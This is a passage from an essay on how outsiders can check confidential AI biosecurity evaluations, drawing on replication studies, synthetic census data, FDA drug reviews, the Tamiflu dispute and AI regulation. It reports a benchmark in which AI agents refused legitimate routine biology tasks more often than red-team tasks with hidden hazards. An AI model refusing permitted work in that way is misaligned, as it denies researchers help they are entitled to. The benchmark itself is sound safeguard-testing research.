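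Replication takes far more labor. Active Site's 153 participants would have spent nearly 24,000 hours in the laboratory if they had all attended every session. Novices are easy to find, but virologists are scarce, and those who helped write a test can't take part in a trial that uses it. Parallel trials of experts should therefore recruit from one pool and randomly assign each person to a site, so that the sites don't compete for the same people or end up with experts of different ability.

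Each additional team adds to the risk of a leak. If each team had a 2% chance of leaking hazardous material, the chance of at least one leak would be 5.9% with three teams. Storing the scores apart from the hazardous text, as proposed for escrow, limits that risk because only one or two people then need to see the tasks and transcripts.

Models also change faster than teams can replicate a trial. A second team that started a year later might have to use a different model, and then nobody could tell whether a different result came from the model or the method. Parallel teams should start together, as York and Oregon did, and the developer should promise to keep the tested version available until both have finished.

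### What to share and what to build separately

Teams need enough in common to compare their answers, but anything they share can contain an error that none of them notices. For an uplift study with two teams, a reasonable division would be:

| Part of the study | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question, main outcome and smallest effect that matters | Shared | Otherwise the teams may answer different questions |
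| Model version and safeguards | Shared | A different model would make disagreements impossible to interpret |
| Participants | One pool, randomly divided | Keeps the two groups similar |
| Tasks | Half shared, half written by each team | The shared half allows comparison, and the rest can expose flaws in it |
| Prompts, tools and training for participants | Separate | One team may get more out of the model than the other |
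| Marking | Separate, with each team also marking a random sample of the other's answers | Exposes scoring errors |
| Data cleaning and analysis code | Separate, starting from the raw records | The Cancer Society's missing deaths were invisible in the finished file |
| Interpretation | Separate at first | Stops one team's conclusion from influencing the other's |

Someone outside both teams should challenge whatever the teams share. This person would answer the shared tasks without seeing the answer key, as in the audit of private test questions, and check that the model supplied is the one the developer plans to release. By the arithmetic above, this could help more than adding a fourth or fifth team.

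The teams should then compare their work in stages. Silberzahn and colleagues let their teams read one another's methods while the results were still hidden, so that nobody could favor a method because of its result. The uplift teams could do the same, correct any clear mistakes and then exchange results. If two teams' results differ by more than a limit the teams set in advance, each would run the other's code on its own data. If both programs give the same result on the same data, the difference between the teams probably lies in the participants, the tasks or the help they received from the model. If the programs give different results, the teams can compare the code line by line.

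They also need a rule for what the developer does in the meantime. It would be better to use the pooled estimate that both teams had planned than to always act on the most alarming estimate, because adding teams would then make a false alarm more likely. In the soccer study, the most alarming estimate came from the team whose interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The developer would keep the stronger safeguards in place if the pooled estimate's confidence interval still included an effect large enough to worry about.

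## Publishing code with synthetic or redacted data

Only a few teams can ever get access to a confidential study, but many more people can look for mistakes in the analysis if the evaluator publishes the code that turned the raw records into results. Code is easier to check when readers can run it, which requires data. In place of the confidential file, the evaluator can publish synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical structure of the real ones.

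The US Census Bureau has tried this on a large scale. Outside researchers wrote programs using synthetic records, and the bureau's staff ran those programs on the real ones.

### Artificial people and businesses

The SIPP Synthetic Beta imitates a confidential file that links a household survey to tax and benefit records. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* explains that staff estimate how all the variables vary together, then replace the real values with random draws from that model. If the model predicted that 40-year-old nurses earn $60,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000, the program would replace each such nurse's salary with a random draw from that distribution. The bureau repeats the whole process to make four files, so analysts can see how much a result depends on the random draws.

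The Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database does the same for workplaces. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database*, the database has 21 million records covering 1976 to 2000.

Running a researcher's program on the real data is called validation:

1. The researcher applies for the synthetic file. The bureau checks only whether the file contains the variables she needs.
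2. She writes her program and tests it on the synthetic records.
3. Staff run the program on the confidential records.
4. Staff check that the output doesn't expose anyone's data, then send her the approved results.

Vilhuber (2024), who ran the Cornell University server where researchers used synthetic data, recalls in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale* that faulty code caused many delays. Some researchers typed intermediate results into their programs instead of letting the programs calculate them, so a number from the synthetic data could end up in an analysis of the real data. He now recommends containers, which bundle a program with all the software it needs. An AI evaluator that publishes code should also use containers, because readers may otherwise spend their time fixing software conflicts instead of finding mistakes.

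### How far the results diverged

Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, ran the same analyses on the synthetic household file and the real one. Both work at the Census Bureau. For simple descriptions such as means and medians, the typical synthetic result was within 8% of the real one. For statistical models, the typical error was 24%, or 12% without one set of results on disability insurance. They also compared the conclusions that a researcher would draw from 94 regression estimates:

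| Synthetic result compared with the real one | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 59 (63%) |
| Missed a significant relationship | 31 (33%) |
| Found a significant relationship that the real data didn't show | 2 (2%) |
| Found a significant relationship in the opposite direction | 2 (2%) |

Far more real relationships disappeared in the synthetic data than false ones appeared, probably because replacing real values with modeled ones adds noise. In an uplift study, this pattern would tend to falsely reassure readers by obscuring a real effect of AI. Readers should therefore use synthetic data to test the code and never to estimate the effect of AI.

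Synthetic data can also lose a feature that its makers didn't think to model. *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server*, a preliminary paper by Vilhuber and Abowd (2015), describes how three economists studied wives' share of couples' income. In several datasets, the number of couples changed abruptly at the point where the wife began to earn more than her husband. The synthetic file showed no such break. The economists asked for validation, and the break appeared when staff ran the same program on the real records.

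The bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish results without validation. But by August 2015, researchers on only 5 of the 79 projects using the synthetic business data had asked for it. Some of the other projects may never have produced a result worth validating.

### What became of the service

The Cornell server had about 300 registered users by the time it closed in 2022. Vilhuber concludes that the synthetic data failed in its main aim, replacing the confidential data, since almost no published article relied on the synthetic results. It was still good enough for developing code. Validation initially took a few weeks, compared with many months to get into a research data center, but new privacy rules later slowed validation.

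The household service continues, but since July 2024 researchers have downloaded the files to their own computers, and the bureau accepts programs for validation twice a month. A simple request can take as little as seven business days. The current files date from 2018. The business database is still an experimental product, and the bureau is researching a successor.

Stanley and Totty warn that the household service would be hard to expand because staff vetted the code and the output by hand. An AI evaluator would receive fewer requests and handle much smaller files. It could publish crude artificial records, which are enough for testing code, and promise to run any critic's corrected program on the real data within a few weeks.

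### Certificates from cascad

Readers of published code also need to know that it produced the published numbers. In France, the nonprofit agency cascad checks this for studies that use confidential data. Pérignon founded it with Christophe Hurlin in 2019, as he explains in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*. A cascad reviewer recreates the study's computing environment, runs its code on the original data, and compares every number in the tables with the published one.

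For confidential records, cascad works with CASD, a secure data center. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, the reviewer gets temporary access to a virtual machine containing the code and data. The check should take four weeks at most. It costs €500, plus €2,000 for the secure environment after a project's first certification. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot.

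This basic check is worth paying for. In one project, 168 teams analyzed the same financial data, and cascad tested whether their code reproduced their results. Pérignon reports that the code gave exactly the same results only 52% of the time.

However, a program that wrongly excludes some people will exclude them again when a reviewer runs it, and the study will still earn its certificate. Pérignon stresses that checking reproducibility is separate from judging a paper's scientific merit. A certificate on an AI evaluation should therefore come with the reviewer's full report, so that nobody mistakes the certificate for approval of the test.

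### A coding slip and a grading slip

In a hypothetical uplift trial, 200 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, half using an AI model and half using only the internet. Graders score each person out of 10, and 6 or more is a success. People who leave early should count as failures, and the data file records their score as 99. But the evaluator's program counts them as successes because 99 is above 6.

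The evaluator publishes the program with eight synthetic records:

| Person | Group | Score | Program's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 7 | Success | Success |
| 2 | AI | 4 | Failure | Failure |
| 3 | AI | 8 | Success | Success |
| 4 | AI | 3 | Failure | Failure |
| 5 | Internet | 6 | Success | Success |
| 6 | Internet | 99 | Success | Failure |
| 7 | Internet | 2 | Failure | Failure |
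| 8 | Internet | 5 | Failure | Failure |

The program reports two successes in each group, and a reader who looks at person 6 can see why that is wrong. But she can't tell how much the error matters until the evaluator runs her corrected program on the real data. Suppose each group has 100 people. In the AI group, 30 succeeded and 10 left early; in the internet group, 15 succeeded and 25 left early. The faulty program counts people who left early as successes, so it gives a success rate of 40% for both groups and shows no uplift. The corrected program gives 30% and 15%, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.01).

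A reader who runs the program can find this slip only if the synthetic file contains a 99. If the evaluator removes missing scores before making the synthetic records, the program will appear to work. The Census Bureau's current household file imitates the pattern of missing values too, and an AI evaluator should do the same.

Now suppose the program is correct, but the graders wrongly failed ten people in the AI group who used a valid method that the marking scheme didn't mention. The true success rate in that group is 40%, but the graders' marks put it at 30%. The synthetic records are modelled on those marks, so they reproduce the low scores and show no sign of the error. A reader can't re-mark person 2's answer, because person 2 is invented and there is no answer to mark.

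The same distinction applies to other mistakes:

| Mistake | Can a reader find it with code and synthetic data? |
|---|---|
| Wrong exclusions | Usually, by counting the records before and after each step |
| Miscoded variables | Usually, by comparing the code with the definitions of the variables |
| Wrong statistical test | Yes, by comparing the code with the study's plan |
| Unreported analyses | Sometimes, if the evaluator left them in the code |
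| Bad grading | No, because she needs the answers |
| Corrupt or missing records | No, because she needs the original files |
| Unsound questions | No, because she needs the questions and the key |

In the air-pollution case, programming errors dropped thousands of women from the Cancer Society study. A reader who ran those programs on artificial records might have noticed that they dropped former smokers. But she could not have discovered that the pollution measurements overstated sulfate levels, because that error was in the data rather than the code.

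### The STREAM reporting standard

AI developers usually publish a written summary of their biology tests, called a model report or system card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what these reports should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
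| Threat relevance | The threat the test relates to, and a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, and how graders marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and how evaluators got the model to do its best |
| Model performance | Average scores, uncertainty, and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | How human experts scored, and who they were |
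| Interpretation | What the results imply, and what evidence would have changed the conclusion |

If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a bad test. The checklist also doesn't require code or individual scores, so a reader might not be able to find the 99s in the invented trial even with a perfect report.

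*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. OpenAI's report on the o3 model partly or fully met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

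These counts give partial disclosure the same weight as full disclosure, so they somewhat overstate how much the reports disclose. But all three researchers helped write STREAM, and a developer might reasonably dispute some of its criteria. The researchers invited the companies to challenge their assessments. The reports are also old by the standards of the field, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was generally becoming more detailed.

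None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the evidence that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details, such as a pathogen's name, from sample questions, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 study.

Missing context can change what a score seems to mean. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. On SecureBio's harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named its format, but SecureBio published its recommended method only later, so readers of the original report could hardly have known that o3 might have improved on o1 despite the identical scores.

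Biological hazards don't explain most gaps in AI reporting. Reuel and colleagues, who proposed the Evaluation Cards format, examined public results from 635 benchmarks on many subjects. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or a model setting, though few of those details could help anyone build a weapon.

### Two public tasks out of 107

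Published sample questions help readers understand a test, but readers can learn little from them about the questions they can't see. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents refuse dangerous biology requests and accept legitimate ones. It includes 61 "Routine" tasks based on published research and 46 "Red-Team" tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. The researchers published one task of each kind and restricted access to the full set.

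The two public tasks illustrate the idea clearly. One is a request for help producing a protein that turns out to be a toxin, and the other resembles work on an antivenom. But they are weak evidence about the other 105 tasks. If a fifth of all the tasks were flawed, two chosen at random would both be sound about 64% of the time. Finding two sound tasks at random would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a flaw rate above about 78%. The makers presumably chose these two because they were good illustrations, which makes them even weaker evidence than a random pair.

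The benchmark's main finding depends on those hidden tasks. Most of the AI systems tested refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks. Wintermute and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards react to alarming words instead of the underlying biology. They may well be right, but if some of the hidden hazards could not be detected from the files provided, accepting those tasks would not be a failure of the safeguards. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks and reviewed them internally, so an outsider with restricted access would need to check whether each hazard is there and whether a competent biologist could find it.

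Of 5,136 runs, 509 produced no usable record, and the reported refusal rates count these runs as not blocked. If a system refused in 40% of its runs and another 10% produced no usable record, its refusal rate among the remaining runs would be 44%. A table listing only the task number, task type, system and outcome of every run would let anyone calculate the rates with and without the runs that lack a usable record.

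### Synthetic transcripts and real scores

An evaluator could publish synthetic transcripts, which imitate the conversations between a model and its testers, but this is riskier than publishing synthetic salaries. Stanley and Totty note that synthetic data can be too accurate and reproduce many of the original records, although they haven't found this to be a practical problem with large surveys. A language model that learned from real transcripts could likewise repeat their hazardous passages.

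A synthetic transcript could be dangerous even if it copies no sentences from a real one. A made-up salary protects a nurse's privacy because it isn't hers, but correct instructions for making a weapon are just as useful if the person asking for them is fictional. If the evaluator changes the biology enough to make the transcript safe, readers can no longer use it to judge whether the graders marked the original correctly. It would be better to write transcripts about something harmless, such as baking bread, in the same format as the real ones. Readers could then check whether the grading software handles refusals and cut-off answers properly, though only people with access to the real transcripts could check the judgments about biology.

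For many checks, the evaluator can publish the real scores under random question numbers, as proposed for escrow, instead of using synthetic data. Such a file usually reveals little about biology, and the code for analyzing it fits within the Frontier Model Forum's public tier. Uplift studies need more care because a participant's age, employer and specialty might identify them. The evaluator can remove those details or replace them with synthetic ones while keeping the real scores.

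Real scores let readers check the statistics, and they can also point to faulty questions. Suppose ten models answer a question, and the five weakest get it right while the five strongest get it wrong. If the five correct answers were distributed at random among the models, this would happen only once in 252 questions. One such question in a large test could be a coincidence, but several would justify having an outside virologist check their answer keys. Synthetic scores might lose this pattern, just as the synthetic household file lost the break in couples' incomes.

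The scores are more useful if the evaluator records the reason for each zero, such as a wrong answer, a refusal, a token limit or a lost connection to a tool. A reader could then see that a model had refused 40 of 100 questions and ask the evaluator to test a version that doesn't refuse them.

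## Drug regulators and companies' confidential trial data

AI evaluators can usually choose whether to publish their code or open their files, but a drug company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must give its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA staff check the data in confidence and later publish part of their reviews. Researchers have compared those reviews with journal articles about the same trials to find out what the reviewers knew that journal readers didn't.

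### How the FDA reviews a drug

A typical application goes through these steps:

1. Before a trial, the company files a protocol that states exactly how it will collect and analyze the data. It must register every trial that it intends to use in the application.
2. The company reports the results by the planned methods and submits the raw data, down to the records of individual patients.
3. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses. They can also vary them, for example by treating people who dropped out in a different way.
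4. Inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trial and compare the submitted data with the clinics' own records.
5. If the decision is difficult, the FDA may consult a committee of outside experts, who usually meet in public. It doesn't have to follow their advice.
6. After approving a drug, the FDA publishes its staff's reviews, with trade secrets and personal details redacted.

Inspections can reveal errors in the records that rerunning the analysis would only reproduce. An inspector of AI evaluations could similarly compare the transcripts in the file with the developer's server logs.

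### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) draws on FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all. Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues looked for a journal article on each trial and compared the article's main result with the FDA's verdict. The FDA counted a trial as positive if the drug beat a placebo on the main outcome named in the protocol, and as questionable if, for example, the drug failed on that outcome but did well on several others.

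| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

According to the FDA, 51% of the trials were positive. In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%, looked positive.

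Two kinds of selective reporting produced this gap. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, to be positive. Leaving the other trials unpublished therefore raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and the 11 misleading articles raised it to 94%. Nine of those articles left out the planned main outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favorable result.

A reader with a complete list of trials would have noticed the missing ones, but would also have needed the protocol or the FDA's review to spot a switched outcome. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a later analysis that added 31 newer trials, also found that five of the 15 negative trials that journals published as negative had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked.

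The comparison is less informative about the statisticians' work, because Turner and colleagues didn't count the mistakes that FDA staff found by rerunning analyses. Their study is mainly evidence for registering trials and setting their protocols in advance.

Turner and colleagues combined all the trials of each drug and found that every drug worked better than the placebo, so the FDA's figures don't mean that half of the drugs were useless. The average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. A typical trial had about 150 patients. If they were split equally between drug and placebo, the trial would have a little under a 50% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.31, so about half the trials should miss the benefit even if the drugs work. But a researcher who used the journals' figure to plan a new trial would recruit only about 57% of the patients she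 needed.

Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished even though the results had appeared in those articles. They also couldn't tell whether companies had held back the unpublished results or journals had rejected them.

### What the FDA knew and doctors didn't

The FDA had this information when it approved the drugs, the earliest of them in 1987, but this did little to correct the journals that doctors read. A regulator can make a well-informed decision in private while everyone else still relies on the misleading version. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

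Releasing the reviews doesn't always fill the gap either. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* describes a request to the FDA for everything it could release on six antidepressants. The files omitted the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found figures for four of the nine on a drug company's website.

Reporting has improved since. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Published trials overstated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. Rules requiring companies to register trials and report results publicly were introduced between the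 two groups of drugs. They may explain some of the improvement, but a comparison of 16 drugs can't prove it.

### The dispute over Tamiflu

Outsiders sometimes want to check a company's evidence themselves. Medtronic released its trial data through the YODA project within months of agreeing to. For years, Roche resisted releasing its trial data on the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu).

The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu before the 2009 pandemic. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes how health agencies in the United States, Europe and Australia expected the drug to reduce the complications of influenza. Most of these expectations, and perhaps all, came from a single 2003 article that combined ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. The FDA knew about the same trials and had concluded that they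 did not show fewer complications. It made Roche say so on the label, but it never challenged the other US agencies that were claiming more.

Doshi and colleagues were updating an evidence review for Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews. They wanted Roche's clinical study reports, which run to hundreds or thousands of pages per trial and include the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables of results.

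| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | Roche declined to send data because another group was starting a similar analysis |
| December 2009 | Roche publicly promised "full study reports" on the ten trials within days |
| August 2010 | Roche said it had supplied about 3,200 pages, which the reviewers described as a fraction of the full reports |
| November 2010 | The European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced that it would make study reports public as standard practice after deciding on a drug |
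| April 2011 | Roche told the reviewers that they had all the detail they needed |
| 2011 | The reviewers obtained tens of thousands of pages from the EMA through a freedom-of-information request |
| April 2014 | Cochrane published a review based on 107 study reports for Tamiflu and a similar drug |

The reviewers refused to sign Roche's proposed confidentiality agreement, which would have made all the data confidential and barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. METR, by contrast, could say publicly that it was reviewing Anthropic's report.

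The reviewers also found that the EMA lacked full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. Roche had defended its refusal partly by saying that reviewing detailed data was the regulators' job.

### What the full reports settled

The reviewers had already learned from the partial files that serious adverse events had occurred in some trials but were missing from the published articles. The finished review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It shortened symptoms by 29 hours in otherwise healthy children. People who took the drug as a preventive were less likely to develop symptoms. Treatment caused one extra case of vomiting for every 22 adults treated.

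Jefferson and colleagues found that Tamiflu had no significant effect on hospital admissions. Treated adults reported less pneumonia, but the difference was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. None of the trials had defined pneumonia, a problem that even access to complete files can't fix. The reviewers therefore concluded that the trials could not show whether Tamiflu prevents complications.

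Genentech, Roche's US subsidiary, rejected the review's overall conclusions in its *Response to Cochrane’s Review of Tamiflu Clinical Data* and cited the decisions of 100 regulators. This was a weak answer on complications, because the one approval it described in detail, from the FDA, was for reducing the severity and duration of symptoms, and the FDA had refused to endorse the stronger claim about complications. According to the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford (CEBM, 2014), Roche also sent Cochrane formal feedback accusing the reviewers of "basic errors". CEBM's *New Zealand’s Medsafe Medicines Committee rejects Cochrane review findings* (2014) reports that a committee of New Zealand's medicines regulator rejected the review's findings.

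Some critics accepted the data but objected to the presentation. Two risk-communication experts quoted in Nature's *Tamiflu report comes under fire* complained that the press release had rounded 17 hours down to "just half a day" and omitted the larger benefit in children.

The scientific disagreement was narrower than the public argument. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Hurt and Kelly, 2016) compared the Cochrane review with a later Roche-funded analysis of individual patient data. Both found that oseltamivir shortened symptoms by a day or less. Cochrane's reviewers counted everyone in the trials. The Roche-funded team also analyzed participants with laboratory-confirmed influenza separately, and found that only they benefited.

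Analyzing all patients and analyzing only those infected with influenza are both defensible. Doctors often have to prescribe before they know whether a patient has influenza, so the result for all patients is useful to them. The result for infected patients is better for learning how the drug works, because a drug that acts on the virus should help only them. But Jefferson and colleagues found that treated patients were less likely to show a large rise in antibodies. If researchers use an antibody test to identify infected patients, the drug can change who is in that group, and the comparison is no longer properly randomized.

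The hardest question was whether Tamiflu saves the lives of severely ill patients, whom the trials had not studied. Hurt and Kelly relied on observational studies, in which doctors rather than chance decided who got the drug. One Roche-funded analysis of 78 such studies, covering more than 29,000 patients, found that adults treated within 48 hours had half the odds of dying that untreated adults had. Critics disputed its methods, but Hurt and Kelly thought the evidence was consistent enough to justify keeping stockpiles for severe cases.

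CEBM's *Cochrane reviewers respond to Van Tam et al’s Lancet editorial* reports the reviewers' claim that their own trial results allowed them to dismiss the idea that Tamiflu protects against complications. This claim is too strong, because the confidence interval for hospital admissions extended almost one percentage point in each direction. In the Roche-funded analysis of the trials, only 1.7% of infected patients on placebo went to the hospital, so an interval that wide could include a reduction of about half.

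Researchers still disagreed after they got access to the reports, but the access made their disagreement more useful. By 2016 they were arguing about which patients to count and how far to trust observational studies, instead of guessing what Roche's files contained.

European rules changed during the dispute. The European Parliament passed the Clinical Trials Regulation in the same month as the Cochrane review. The regulation requires companies to submit study reports for a public database once regulators have decided whether to approve a drug. In Health Action International's *Tamiflu review shows desperate need for full clinical trials data transparency*, campaigners welcomed the regulation but wanted companies to disclose all their trial data. Later in 2014, the EMA adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports in new applications, with personal data and some commercial details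 removed.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The FDA gets the data because a company can't sell a drug without its approval. AI developers in the United States and Europe don't need a regulator's approval before releasing a model, so they may refuse to give an evaluator the complete files. The EMA's missing reports show that a regulator must also remember to ask. A law on AI evaluations should require developers to hand over the complete files by default, including abandoned runs, so that evaluators don't have to guess what to request.

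Drug trials also have more uniform outcomes than AI uplift studies. Turner and colleagues could combine 74 trials because all compared a drug with a placebo in the short-term treatment of depression. AI uplift studies have used tasks ranging from written plans to eight weeks of laboratory work. A regulator could require a few standard tasks in every study and let evaluators add their own. It would need to define success precisely, or reviewers might later face the same problem they had with pneumonia in the Tamiflu trials.

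A drug company has to show that its product has an effect, so a small or careless trial usually hurts its application. An AI developer that wants to show its model is safe hopes to find no effect, and a small or careless study makes that result more likely. Copying the FDA's test for significance for AI evaluations would therefore reward bad studies.

Regulators could instead make the developer rule out any effect large enough to matter. Suppose they set that threshold at an increase of five percentage points in novices' success rate. Active Site's trial would not pass, because its confidence interval extended to an increase of 6.9 points. If about 6% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial would need roughly 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing, compared with 77 in Active Site's AI group. That would be expensive, and a developer might reasonably prefer to add the safeguards.

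Uplift studies could also borrow a cheaper idea from drug research. Many antidepressant trials include a third group that takes an established drug. If that drug also fails to beat the placebo, researchers call the trial failed, because it evidently couldn't detect a treatment that works. An uplift study could include a group with help from an experienced human tutor. If the tutor made no difference either, the study would be poor evidence that the AI didn't help.

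The FDA has its own medical and statistical reviewers. An agency checking AI-biosecurity evaluations would likewise need its own virologists, engineers and statisticians, and it couldn't expect the developers to have done much of the checking. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies and gave seven of them 0% for the role of internal audit.

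A drug also stays the same for decades. Patients still take antidepressants that the FDA approved in the 1980s, so Turner and colleagues' findings were useful 20 years later. A five-year argument over a language model's test results would probably outlast the model, so the review would have to start while the developer was still testing. Late corrections would still have some value, because evaluators reuse questions on new models and a wrong answer key could affect next year's scores too.

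The reasons for secrecy also differ. Roche cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property. Researchers can usually protect patients by removing names, and commercial secrets lose value with time, but a hazardous laboratory method can remain dangerous for much longer. An AI regulator therefore could not publish as much of its evidence as the EMA does, and a group like Cochrane might never see the test questions. Outsiders would then struggle to find the regulator's mistakes, so a second vetted team should check a sample of its reviews. Doshi and colleagues pointed out that Roche's reasons did not seem to apply to the protocols and analysis plans. Similarly, an AI regulator could publish the statistical plan, the number of tests and its verdict on each.

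### Legal powers over AI developers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the FDA's access. Under Articles 91 and 92, the European Commission can request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But the developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission's decision.

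Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. They propose three levels of access. The lowest would give evaluators only the model's outputs and minimal information about it. A biologist with only this access could test the model but could not check the developer's own results.

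California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer also wouldn't violate its framework by refusing an outside review of its biology tests if it had never promised one. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers, but the audits haven't begun yet.

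The UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Their staff can run their own tests, which is a real advantage over a reviewer who only reads reports. But the developer decides what access to give and for how long. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas FDA reviewers typically spend months on a drug application.

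In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger laws in its Advanced AI Framework. Large developers would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and question staff. The evaluator would then publish a review, including an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. She would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to publish her concerns, so the developer could not veto the review, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones.

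These are one company's proposals for its own regulation, but most of them would make mistakes easier to find. The enforcement options are weaker. Anthropic suggests that an agency might have power to block further releases, and lists several possible limits on that power. Under one of them, the agency could act only if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would also give the agency less power than FDA staff, who can reject a company's conclusion after rerunning its analysis. If a developer and its evaluator both relied on a wrong answer key, an agency limited in this way might discover the error and have no grounds to block the model.

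## Disclosure on a fixed date

Turner's team could compare journal articles with the FDA's verdicts because the agency eventually released its reviews, though some only on request. A sunset clause makes release the default by ending a restriction on a set date unless someone shows why it should continue, so outsiders don't have to persuade whoever holds the files. The US government has such a rule for its own secrets, and AI evaluators could learn from its successes and failures.

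### The 25-year rule

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) requires officials to choose a date or event for declassifying information when they classify it. If they can't name an earlier one, the default is 10 years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on December 31 of the 25th year after their creation, whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

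An agency head can exempt specific information on nine grounds. One covers information whose release would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. The agency must "clearly and demonstrably" expect the harm. At least a year before the deadline, it has to describe the information, explain why it must stay secret, and propose a new date or an event that others can verify. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from several departments, can refuse the exemption, and the agency can then appeal only to the President.

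Exempt records face new deadlines at 50 and 75 years. According to the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO, 2025), agencies don't need the panel's approval to withhold the identities of human sources or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction at 50 years, but they do at 75. ISOO's list of approved exemptions (2026) allows the CIA to withhold information on such weapons at all three deadlines.

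Two details of the order would cause problems in an AI evaluation. The 25-year deadline applies only to records worth keeping permanently, and an agency can generally keep other records classified until it destroys them. Also, when an agency files records as a block, the 25 years run from the newest record. An evaluator under a similar rule could postpone release forever by adding each new model's results to the same file.

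### Exemptions and backlogs

Automatic declassification takes a lot of labor, because agencies try to find everything they want to exempt before the deadline. infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017) reports that in fiscal year 2016, agencies reviewed about 102 million pages under their automatic and other review programs and declassified 44 million. A record that concerns several agencies may need a decision from each of them. To speed up these decisions, the State Department now lets other agencies release most of its information from 2006 or earlier without asking it first, according to a notice from ISOO (2026).

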